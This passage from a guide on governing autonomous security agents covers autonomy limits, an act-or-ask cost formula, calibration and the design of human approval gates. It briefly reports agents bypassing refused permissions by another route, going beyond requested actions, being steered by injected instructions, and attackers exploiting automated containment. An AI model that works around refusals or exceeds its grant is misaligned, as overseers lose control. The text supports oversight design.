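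A row can cap the total number of actions of one type, such as isolations per day. It can also restrict the order of actions, for example by requiring approval for any message to an outsider after the agent has read a mailbox. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents software that checks such rules while the agent is producing its next tool call. Neither kind of limit helps against a harmful sequence that nobody foresaw.

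### The row for the isolation agent

A first draft of the example firm's row might read, "The agent isolates infected machines and escalates when appropriate." If the agent finds malware on the order server at 3 a.m., this draft leaves open whether it must ask, whom it should ask and whether it may act while it waits. The AI model would decide what is appropriate, and it might decide differently the next night. An administrator could not turn the sentence into a product setting. An auditor could not find a breach, because any choice would comply.

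A complete row settles these points in advance:

| Decision | Isolating infected computers |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Starts when a security product reports malware on a workstation or server |
| Autonomy by class | **Read L4:** device, login and network records; no mailboxes. **Write L3:** isolates workstations above the confidence threshold, up to 10 an hour and 20 a day. **Write L2:** isolates servers, workstations on the exception list and anything beyond those limits; disables accounts. **Delete L2:** kills processes, quarantines files. **Send and spend L1:** drafts messages and recommends paid analyses |
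| Accountable person | The SOC manager, by name |
| Gate | The SOC manager on duty approves every server before isolation. An analyst approves the other L2 actions. At night, the contractor's analyst may not approve a server and phones the duty manager. The help desk can reconnect any workstation, and the duty manager can switch the agent off |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | A mistake or an injected instruction could stop 20 employees from working. Every isolation alerts the duty manager, and the help desk can reconnect a workstation within ten minutes |
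| What reopens the row | One wrong server isolation, ten wrong workstation isolations in a quarter, or a new AI model in the agent. Expires after six months |

The agent is not authorized to change permissions, so the firm should remove the tool for doing so from its account. The exception list contains the help desk's computers and any workstation that controls machinery. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, because if IT has labelled a server as a workstation, the agent will treat it as one.

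An easy way to find remaining gaps is to give two colleagues the row and ten past alerts, and ask each colleague what the agent should do about every alert. The row needs another sentence wherever their answers differ.

### A row for a penetration-testing agent

For penetration testing, much of the row already exists in the rules of engagement, a document that human testers and their client agree on before the test begins. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a widely known standard for penetration testers, separates the scope, which defines what they will test, from the rules, which define how. Testers must not start until the client has signed a permission that describes the scope and warns that systems may become unstable.

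The template that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2008 covers most of the decisions in a matrix row. It has places for the names of everyone involved, testing hours, permitted and forbidden activities, data handling, and the conditions for halting and resuming. It also includes an "exclude list" of systems that testers must not touch. The test leader and the client's senior management sign it.

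An agent needs explicit checks for things a human tester would notice, such as an address that now belongs to another company or an overloaded server. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), an early version from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, therefore requires a scope check before each action, a fixed list of protected systems and a human decision before anything irreversible. It also requires a cumulative risk score, to account for actions that carry more risk in sequence than individually.

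The security company Rapid7 describes an agent that already works similarly. It checks every action against the authorised scope, and if it discovers a system outside that scope, it reports the system without probing it. A human tester currently approves every dynamic test (one run against a live system). Rapid7 designed the agent so that low-risk, read-only actions could later run without approval.

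The example firm's row takes that further step for scanning only:

| Decision | Quarterly test of the internal network |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Starts when the test lead and the chief information security officer have signed the rules of engagement |
| Autonomy by class | **Read L3:** scans listed systems between 20:00 and 05:00, within a set rate; may prove access to personal data but not open it. **Write L2:** creates test accounts and files. **Delete L2:** runs attacks that could crash a service or destroy data, only on a separate copy of the order system. **Send L0:** human testers send any simulated phishing emails. **Spend L3:** up to €200 of computing per test |
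| Accountable person | The penetration test lead, by name |
| Gate | The test lead approves each write and delete. The agent reports systems outside the scope and leaves them alone. The test lead or the SOC manager on duty can stop the test |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | Scanning could crash an old device. The agent halts if a system stops responding, and the system's owner is on call |
| What reopens the row | Any action outside the scope, any outage, or a change to the agent or the list of systems. Expires when the test ends |

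An attack that could crash a service counts as a delete because a crash, like killing a process, would erase the contents of the service's memory. Scanning is only a read, but the row limits its rate because enough requests can overload a fragile device.

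## Calculating when the agent should act and when it should ask

The example firm's row lets its agent isolate workstations "above the confidence threshold" but gives no number. The firm can calculate the threshold as the probability of a real attack at which its average loss would be the same whether the agent acts at once or asks first.

### The break-even probability

The calculation needs four quantities:

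- p is the probability that the attack is real, given what the agent has found.
- F is the cost of a wrong containment.
- D is the extra loss from a real attack while the agent waits for a person.
- r is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time.

Suppose for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the agent acts at once, the firm loses F whenever the alert is false, which is (1 − p)F on average. If the agent asks, the firm always pays r and also loses D if the attack is real, which is r + pD on average. Acting is cheaper when

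(1 − p)F < r + pD

and solving for p gives

p > (F − r) / (F + D)

Any damage the attacker did before the agent reached its decision is the same either way, so it drops out.

The figures below are invented, with r = $25, or about 20 minutes of an analyst's time.

| Target | F | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, slow review | $500 | $20,000 | 0.02 |
| Workstation, quick review | $500 | $2,000 | 0.19 |
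| Order server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 0.80 |

The server's F is based on a wrong isolation losing 125 orders, as in the earlier example, at $1,600 each. If a safeguard such as an automatic alert lets the duty manager reconnect the server within five minutes, the firm loses only 25 orders, so F falls to $40,000 and the threshold drops to 0.44.

A threshold of 0.02 means that the firm would accept about 42 wrong isolations to stop one real attack without delay. Those 42 mistakes cost $21,000, about as much as one delayed response plus 43 reviews. But the formula treats each isolation separately, and 42 in one afternoon would cost more than $21,000 because the help desk could not reconnect all the machines promptly. This is why the firm's row includes hourly and daily limits.

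Few alerts reach even a 0.02 probability of being a real attack. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of SOC logs in which only 0.01% of alerts related to true attacks. Starting from that rate, the agent would need evidence about 204 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm to reach 0.02, and about 40,000 times as likely to reach 0.80.

Security products may also use a threshold to decide whether to pass an alert to an analyst or close it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets this threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.09, which is reasonable for asking an analyst to look at an alert but far too low for isolating the order server.

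### What waiting costs

D depends on how much damage an attacker can do before a person answers. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system, averaged 29 minutes in criminal attacks in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, according to CrowdStrike, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

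D can be estimated roughly from the average. Suppose an intruder who reaches a second system costs the example firm another $31,000, and that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, so that an intruder who has not moved yet is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The chance of a breakout within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/29). That is 7% for a two-minute wait and 64% for a 30-minute wait, so D is about $2,000 for the shorter wait and $20,000 for the longer one, the two workstation figures in the table. The agent should therefore ask about anything below 0.19 if analysts answer in two minutes, but only below 0.02 if they take half an hour.

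The exponential distribution is assumed for convenience, since an average does not show how breakout times are spread. Breakout time also starts at first access, whereas the firm's wait starts after the agent has investigated an alert. The intruder may have moved to another machine by then, in which case isolating the first machine prevents less damage and D is smaller.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. However, a hand-off is not yet damage. It became so quick because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in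 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

Many intruders are slow. Kutscher reports a median dwell time (the time an intruder is inside before being detected) of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. A spy who has been reading email for four months will probably do little extra harm in the next half hour, so D is close to zero. A firm can justify a low threshold for suspected ransomware and a much higher one for suspected espionage, even on the same computer.

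### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers sometimes approve isolations that they should reject. If a is the share of wrong containments that the reviewer approves, asking saves only (1 − a)F on a false alert, and the condition for acting becomes

p > ((1 − a)F − r) / ((1 − a)F + D)

If the duty manager approves 90% of wrong server isolations, the server threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.29. It may look as if the agent has earned more freedom, but the agent is exactly as reliable as before. The approval gate has become so weak that it is hardly worth waiting for. The average losses for a server alert with p = 0.5 make this clearer:

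| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | $100,000 |
| The agent asks a perfect reviewer | $25,025 |
| The agent asks a reviewer who approves 90% of wrong isolations | $115,025 |

Removing the weak gate would save the firm about $15,000 on such an alert, while repairing it would save up to $90,000. A firm that calculates a low threshold for an expensive action should therefore examine its review process before it gives the agent more autonomy.

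For cheap actions, review can cost more than it saves. If an analyst approves more than 95% of wrong workstation isolations, each review of a false alert prevents less than $25 of damage on average, so the firm would do better without the review.

Reviewers also reject some correct isolations. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC whose analysts correctly judge 90% of real attacks. When the analysts can review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. These results come from a model with an assumed error rate, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a share b of real attacks and each wrong rejection costs a further M, D in the formula becomes D + bM. With b = 0.1 and M = $500,000, the server threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67, assuming the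 reviewer makes no other mistakes.

Pattern recognition has a similar choice, called the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that, if every error carries one fixed penalty and every rejected case another, a classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. The agent's formula reduces to the same rule when waiting does no harm (D = 0) and the reviewer is perfect. The threshold is then 1 − r/F, or 0.95 for a workstation. The speed of attacks lowers the threshold to 0.19 or 0.02.

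Chow's rule does not account for how well the next person decides. Research on "learning to defer" usually models that person explicitly. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes how Madras and colleagues (2018) used deferral to make the combined decisions of a human and a model more accurate and fairer, and how Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated predicting and deferring as a single problem.

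The example firm's agent should ask where a person is likely to know more, which is not always where the agent is least certain. Suppose two server alerts both have p = 0.5. For the first, the duty manager can check the maintenance calendar and find that engineers are updating the server, but for the second, the manager has only the agent's summary. Asking is much more useful in the first case, but the firm would need records of reviewers' past decisions to turn this into a general rule.

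### What 99% confidence means

The formula needs p for each alert, but vendors often give a general assurance. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, for example, combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications, then disables accounts or contains devices without asking. Microsoft says it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment, based on production data. It tests new detectors in audit mode before broad release. Customers can undo every action or exclude accounts and devices, although Microsoft advises against exclusions.

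A newer feature, still in preview, isolates workstations for a limited time. Microsoft describes a case at the direct-selling company QNET in which the product decided to act 102 seconds after the first detection and isolated the computer at 128 seconds. That is faster than a human review but slower than the 27-second breakout. Microsoft also claims to stop ransomware attacks in three minutes on average and to contain tens of thousands of attacks a month with a "99.99% confidence rating".

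These are all a vendor's figures for its own product. Microsoft's documentation defines the 99% confidence figure as precision, the share of containments that responded to a real attack. If the 99.99% figure also measures precision, it allows one wrong containment in 10,000, compared with one in 100 at 99%.

Precision does not account for missed attacks. Prinos and Brush ran an automated attacker against a small lab network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. After the initial tests, in the runs where Defender contained accounts, it contained essentially only the account the attacker had started from and left alone the others the attacker used, including administrators' accounts. A product that behaved this way could still have perfect precision.

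Precision also depends on how common real attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and reaches 99% precision among customers where 1% of the incidents it examines are real. If only 0.1% are real at the example firm, its precision there falls to about 91%. An overall figure can also hide groups of cases where precision is lower. If 900 containments are correct 99.9% of the time and another 100 are correct 91% of the time, overall precision is still 99%. A firm that requires 95% precision for a particular server cannot tell from the overall figure which group the next isolation belongs to.

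Customers will find it hard to check these error rates. Prinos and Brush note that Defender does not let them see the classifier behind individual containments. In their lab, containment events rose from 111 to 991 in two days, although they had not changed the configuration. The extra events were responses to a simulated attack, so they were not necessarily mistakes, and alerts left over from earlier runs may have contributed. Still, a firm cannot assume that an error rate measured one week will hold the next.

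If a product scores each alert, the firm needs to know whether the scores are calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 80% of alerts with a score of 0.8 are real attacks. If the firm has enough past alerts, it can check this by grouping them by score and measuring the share that were real attacks in each group. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, the firm can correct them statistically.

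Chowdhury and Tanvir tested such corrections on two classifiers using a public network traffic dataset. In their simulation, escalating every alert with a corrected probability of at least 0.09 greatly reduced losses, while escalating only alerts with uncorrected scores of 0.7 or more missed more attacks. The benefit of calibration is hard to isolate because the two rules also use different thresholds. Doubt matters near whatever threshold is used, but their safety rule for doubtful alerts escalates those with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, which the 0.09 threshold would already escalate.

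Agents built on language models need the same check, because "95% confident" in an agent's report is a score like any other. Asking the agent to review its own reasoning is not a substitute. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which self-checking often failed to correct unsupported conclusions.

### Scoring autonomy without prices

The autonomy formula that Mohsin and colleagues propose, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), avoids prices by scoring complexity, risk and trust from 0 to 1. A second formula breaks down trust:

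T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Here E is explainability, P is the system's performance history and U is uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1.

A firm can measure only some of these inputs. P could be the share of past proposals that were right, and U could come from calibrated probabilities. Explainability and complexity have no natural unit, and the formula doesn't convert an outage or a stolen database into a risk score. Mohsin and colleagues give no procedure for scoring the inputs or choosing the weights. In their case study at the simulated port, they report how autonomy grew but never calculate A.

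Small disagreements about the scores can change the outcome. The earlier server example gave A = 0.74, in the Level 3 band, with both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.6. A colleague who sets both weights to 0.8 would get 0.58, which is Level 2. Another who keeps the original weights but lowers trust to 0.4 would get 0.61, which falls between the bands.

The trust formula also lets good explanations make up for bad decisions. With equal weights, an agent that is right only 30% of the time, explains itself perfectly and has an uncertainty score of zero gets T = 0.77, which is higher than the trust score assumed in the server example.

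The break-even formula also has a weak input, D, which a firm cannot directly observe because it never sees what would have happened if it had made the other choice. But people who disagree about D can examine past incidents and debate dollar amounts. It is much harder to find evidence that an agent's explainability is 0.6 rather than 0.8.

### Costs that nobody has estimated

A firm that has never estimated the cost of a wrong isolation can still use the calculation, because the threshold depends mainly on the ratio of D to F. If r is small and the reviewer is good, the threshold is roughly 1 / (1 + D/F), so doubling both costs hardly changes it.

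Cost ranges are often enough to set a threshold. Suppose the example firm thinks that a wrong workstation isolation costs between $250 and $1,000, and that waiting costs between $2,000 and $20,000. The threshold then lies between 0.01 and 0.33. The firm can let the agent act above 0.33, confident that acting is cheaper for any costs in those ranges. For the order server, with F at $200,000 and D anywhere from $10,000 to $500,000, the threshold lies between 0.29 and 0.95. That range is too wide to be much help, so the firm should keep its approval gate until it has better estimates.

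The calculation can also start from the agent's confidence and find how harmful a mistake would have to be before the agent should ask. If the agent is correctly 90% sure that isolation is needed, acting does less harm on average as long as a wrong isolation is less than about nine times as bad as delaying a necessary one. A sales manager who cannot put a price on either may still know whether losing the order server by mistake would be nine times as bad as the delay.

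Rare disasters are harder to handle because an average can make them look trivial. Suppose a wrong server isolation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss. This adds only $5,000 to F and leaves the threshold at 0.80. But if losing $50 million would bankrupt the firm, the average is the wrong measure. The same argument applies to disasters caused by waiting. A 1% chance that ransomware spreads during the wait and costs $20 million adds $200,000 to D, which lowers the threshold to 0.44. The possibility of a disaster therefore does not by itself justify asking, and the firm has to consider which choice makes the disaster more likely.

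### Attackers who want the containment

The formula assumes that containing a real attack does no harm that a reviewer would have avoided. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker can use an organisation's automated containment to lock out its users. In Enriquez's test environment, Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and made the domain inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

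The test covered one small environment, and Enriquez set out to trigger the response, so it does not establish how often this would happen elsewhere. Microsoft declined to comment on the research but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on and exclude selected accounts or devices where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, also considers such features useful, especially for understaffed teams, but warned that attackers can exploit them if nobody tunes them.

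Raising the confidence threshold does not solve this problem, because the mistake was in the choice of response. Hostile activity was taking place in the test, so a detector that reported an attack with 99% confidence would have been right.

To include this in the formula, let G be the damage from containing a real attack that a reviewer would have avoided, for example by keeping one administrator's account open. Acting then costs (1 − p)F + pG on average, and the threshold becomes

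p > (F − r) / (F + D − G)

When G is greater than D + r, no probability is high enough to justify acting alone. An administrator's account that the firm needs for its recovery could easily meet that condition. This supports the example firm's decision to require approval before its agent disables any account.

Automated containment can cause avoidable harm even without a sophisticated attacker. CSO Online also reports a real incident from Enriquez's paper in which, in 2025, Defender responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. Analysts did not realise these restrictions were automatic and mistook them for a spreading attack, which led to an emergency involving the security leadership. The containment was correct, but a clear notification would have avoided much of the disruption.

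### When to forbid the action outright

A flat prohibition requires the agent to get approval for an action, however confident it is. This is better than a calculation if G exceeds D + r, if a mistake could endanger people, or if the firm could not survive the loss. The example firm's exception list includes the workstations that control machinery because a low average cost does not make up for an injury. A prohibition is also safer when attackers can influence the agent's estimate of p, for instance by writing the messages and logs that the agent reads.

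Prohibitions work best on actions that software can recognise. For example, a security product can block any unapproved attempt to isolate one of 200 listed servers. *REFINE* (2026) applies a similarly strict constraint to an outcome, training an agent to close false alerts as accurately as possible without missing any real threat. That is a reasonable aim for an agent that dismisses alerts, but nobody can guarantee it in advance, because an agent that met the constraint on every past alert may still dismiss the next real attack.

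Requiring approval costs the firm money even if nobody calculates the amount. Suppose the agent is correctly 95% sure that the order server is under attack. Acting would cost $10,000 on average and asking a perfect reviewer would cost $47,525, so the approval requirement costs about $37,500 on that alert. The firm may still want the requirement, because it has never checked the calibration of the agent's scores for servers and has only a vague idea of D. Answering faster would make the requirement much cheaper. If the $50,000 figure for D assumes a 30-minute wait, the same exponential estimate gives about $12,300 for a five-minute wait, which cuts the cost of the requirement to about $1,700.

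## Making human approval work under time pressure

The approval requirement for the order server costs the example firm much less if the duty manager answers in five minutes instead of thirty. But a fast answer only helps if the manager still catches the agent's mistakes, and careful checking takes time.

### What an approval request must contain

Suppose the agent wants to isolate the order server at 3 a.m. A prompt reading "Isolate ORD-01? Approve / Deny" leaves the duty manager guessing. A more useful request might contain the following:

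| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Cut ORD-01 off the network, except for its link to the security product |
| Target | The server that takes customer orders; the warehouse system depends on it |
| Evidence for | A program changed 400 files in two minutes, and an administrator logged in from a new address |
| Evidence against | The maintenance calendar lists an update from 02:00 to 04:00; the agent could not read the update log |
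| Cost of waiting | If this is ransomware, it could reach two database servers within minutes |
| Way to undo it | Reconnect from the console in about five minutes; lost orders stay lost |
| Deadline | 03:05, when the request goes to the deputy |

The evidence against isolation needs its own line because a summary that justifies the isolation can easily omit it. If the agent found no such evidence, the line should list what it checked.

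Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a request matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each person 12 proposals from an office agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
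|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two designs includes zero. The volunteers were not security analysts, and even with the best design they approved about a quarter of the unsafe proposals.

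The best design quoted the user's restriction word for word, stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in plain language, and linked that statement to the log. For the example firm, the statement might read, "This would be the third server isolated tonight, and customers could no longer order." The details came from a trusted record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. An approval should cover only the action shown, so the agent has to ask again if it later changes the target.

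A description of a command's effect is more useful to an approver than the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and lists uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found agents' errors faster with a redesigned display, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

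### Who answers at night, and what a refusal covers

Outside working hours, approval requests should go to a named person by phone, because an email to a shared inbox may wait until morning. Under the example firm's rule, the contractor's night analyst must phone the duty manager about any server. The agent could save time by alerting both at once, so that the analyst can check the evidence while the manager gets to a screen.

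If the manager doesn't answer within five minutes, the request should go to a deputy with the same authority. If each of them answers within five minutes 80% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least one will answer 96% of requests within ten minutes. An attack that takes down the firm's messaging system would make both unreachable, so the firm needs a second channel that does not depend on its own network.

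The rule also has to define what a refusal covers. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. At the example firm, an agent refused permission to isolate the order server could cause the same outage by blocking the server at the firewall. A refusal should therefore cover the effect as well as the command, for example "keep the order server reachable until I approve otherwise or new evidence justifies another request."

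### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval. The firm can have the agent refuse, act within narrower limits, or pass the request on.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a system should wait a limited time for authorisation before a high-stakes action and abort if none arrives. This makes sense for Oktenli's main example, a military strike, because a cancelled strike does no irreversible harm. It also suits a penetration test, where the agent can wait until morning to try an attack that might crash a service. During a real intrusion, however, the attacker keeps working after the agent aborts.

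Acting within narrower limits reduces that damage. The agent could block the order server's connections to other internal machines but leave open those it needs to take orders. An attacker might still steal data through the open connections, and the partial block could break something nobody thought of. The narrower action also needs its own approval in advance. Otherwise, the agent would gain a power nobody had approved whenever the approver didn't answer the phone.

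Passing the request on keeps the decision with a person but makes the wait longer, and eventually there is no one left to ask. The example firm could combine the options by adding this to its row: "If the duty manager does not answer within five minutes, the request goes to the deputy. If the deputy does not answer within another five minutes, the agent applies the partial block for up to an hour, without isolating the server, and keeps calling both."

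Approvals need a time limit too. Permission to isolate a server, given at 3:05 because of a suspected attack, should not still be valid at 9:00, when the evidence may have changed and customers are ordering.

### How a queue turns minutes into hours

Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per request on average and can therefore handle 20 an hour. The simplest queue model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around their average (both following exponential distributions). If μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

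W = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | Grows without limit |

Going from 16 to 18 requests an hour doubles the average delay, because the reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 18 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average delay from 30 minutes to less than four. A lone reviewer could cut it to five minutes by spending two minutes on each request instead of three. This makes skimming very tempting when the queue is long, and it would look like an improvement if delay were the only measure.

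In a normal month, the example firm's agent makes one proposal about every seven hours, so the queue is almost always empty. During an attack, the queue can fill because one intruder can affect many machines, each of which raises its own alerts. Attackers also automate their work. Oktenli describes an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which an AI model did most of the work against roughly thirty organisations. If several customers of the same night contractor are attacked at once, they compete for the same analysts.

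The firm's limits on the agent add approval requests during an attack. If malware reaches 60 workstations within an hour, the agent isolates ten alone and has to request approval for the other 50. One analyst would need two and a half hours to review them, while the malware kept spreading. The queue formula underestimates the wait here because it assumes requests arrive independently.

The firm could let the analyst decide on related requests together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend batch review in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* because people judge related actions better when they see them side by side. A single request might propose disconnecting 46 workstations running the same suspected malware and list separately the four where the evidence is weaker. Batching also makes a mistaken approval more damaging. If the file is actually a faulty software update, the analyst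 could disconnect 46 employees with one click, so the request should show what the machines have in common and how the agent ruled out an update.

Reviewers should handle requests that cannot be batched in order of how much harm a delay would cause, not in order of arrival. The firm can also reduce the number of requests by approving harmless actions in advance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do.

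### Whether reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, a Microsoft trial of its own phishing agent with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 reported emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and another worked without them. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing two verdicts in each queue and attaching a plausible explanation to each.

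When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working alone. When it wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of those who saw its verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious.

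That conclusion is reasonable but gives little indication of how well a gate would work. A wrong "malicious" verdict is the closest match to a wrong isolation, and analysts accepted about half of those with or without the agent. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they had a reason to err towards "malicious". They also knew that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time and its "malicious" ones 80%, so some of their extra trust in the "harmless" verdicts was sensible.

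*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the provided checks did not reveal the fault, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an approval was sound.

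Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Part of the gap must be the time spent repairing the fault, so it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults. Participants also seemed to stay alert only briefly after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

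Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval habits. While 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent, Anthropic replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

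Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers also used a practice environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. A duty manager who would have to explain a morning of lost orders might be more careful. Still, the decline within sessions suggests a risk for any gate that sends one person dozens of requests in a night.

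Training may help, although the evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task was 8.3% for US military cadets and 18.2% for the general public. The effort needed to overrule an AI system matters too. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. The example firm will get more approvals if it requires a written reason to refuse a request but only one tap to approve it.

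### The dispute over human approval

Many security leaders think human approval cannot keep up. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, speaking at a conference in March 2026, called a human in the loop "just too slow" against attacks by AI agents. *The Authority Gap Why Human Oversight Fails Agentic Workforce*, an article from the security association ASIS International, calls reliance on a human in the loop a "dangerous fallacy" for high-speed agents. On this view, people should set limits beforehand, when they have time to think, and let software apply them.

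Others want people to keep deciding every consequential action. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance that keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that "humans are still necessary to make decisions, and will be." *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert fatigue, finds that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. It credits analysts with understanding context and being able to recognise new threats, which preset limits may not anticipate.

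Oktenli also argues that if a system acts by default while a person nominally supervises, any action it finishes before the person could intervene was in practice unauthorised. The commander answers for the consequences of a decision they did not make. A SOC manager who receives an alert two seconds after the agent has isolated a server is in the same position.

This is a strong argument against counting a chance to intervene as approval, but it does not rule out letting the agent act alone. When the example firm's SOC manager signs a grant for ten workstation isolations an hour, that signature authorises them in advance. The objection applies if nobody has signed such a grant or if the agent exceeds it. Oktenli also accepts that an agent may act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible.

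Preset limits can let through more unrequested actions than case-by-case approval does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions.

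Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves did not let most of them through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They also approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw than the first group did, even though they received fewer prompts. Fewer requests therefore do not guarantee more careful answers. For the example firm, a row set to "ask" throughout would postpone the decisions that a written rule is supposed to settle.

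Mitchell and colleagues think organisations should repair human oversight instead of abandoning it. They argue that supervising automation gradually erodes the skills a supervisor needs, and recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the AI. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a person can evaluate a search result at leisure but has to authorise an agent's steps while its plan is running. Their position paper does not test whether these remedies work in a SOC. Still, firms that rely on preset limits also need skilled analysts to handle cases outside those limits.

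The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the agencies ask for approval only where the impact is high. They mainly disagree about actions that are both urgent and damaging if wrong, such as isolating the order server. For these actions, approval is worth keeping if a reviewer can usually answer before the damage spreads and catches enough mistakes to justify the wait. Otherwise, a narrower automatic action is better. None of the experiments above had analysts approving containment during a live attack, so a firm has to test how well its own approval step works.

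### Signs of a failing gate

A few figures from the approval log can show that a gate has stopped working, but most of them also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The agent is nearly always right |
| Decisions take seconds | The requests are simple repeats |
| Requests expire unanswered | One unusual night caused most of them |
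| Refusals become rarer | The agent has improved |
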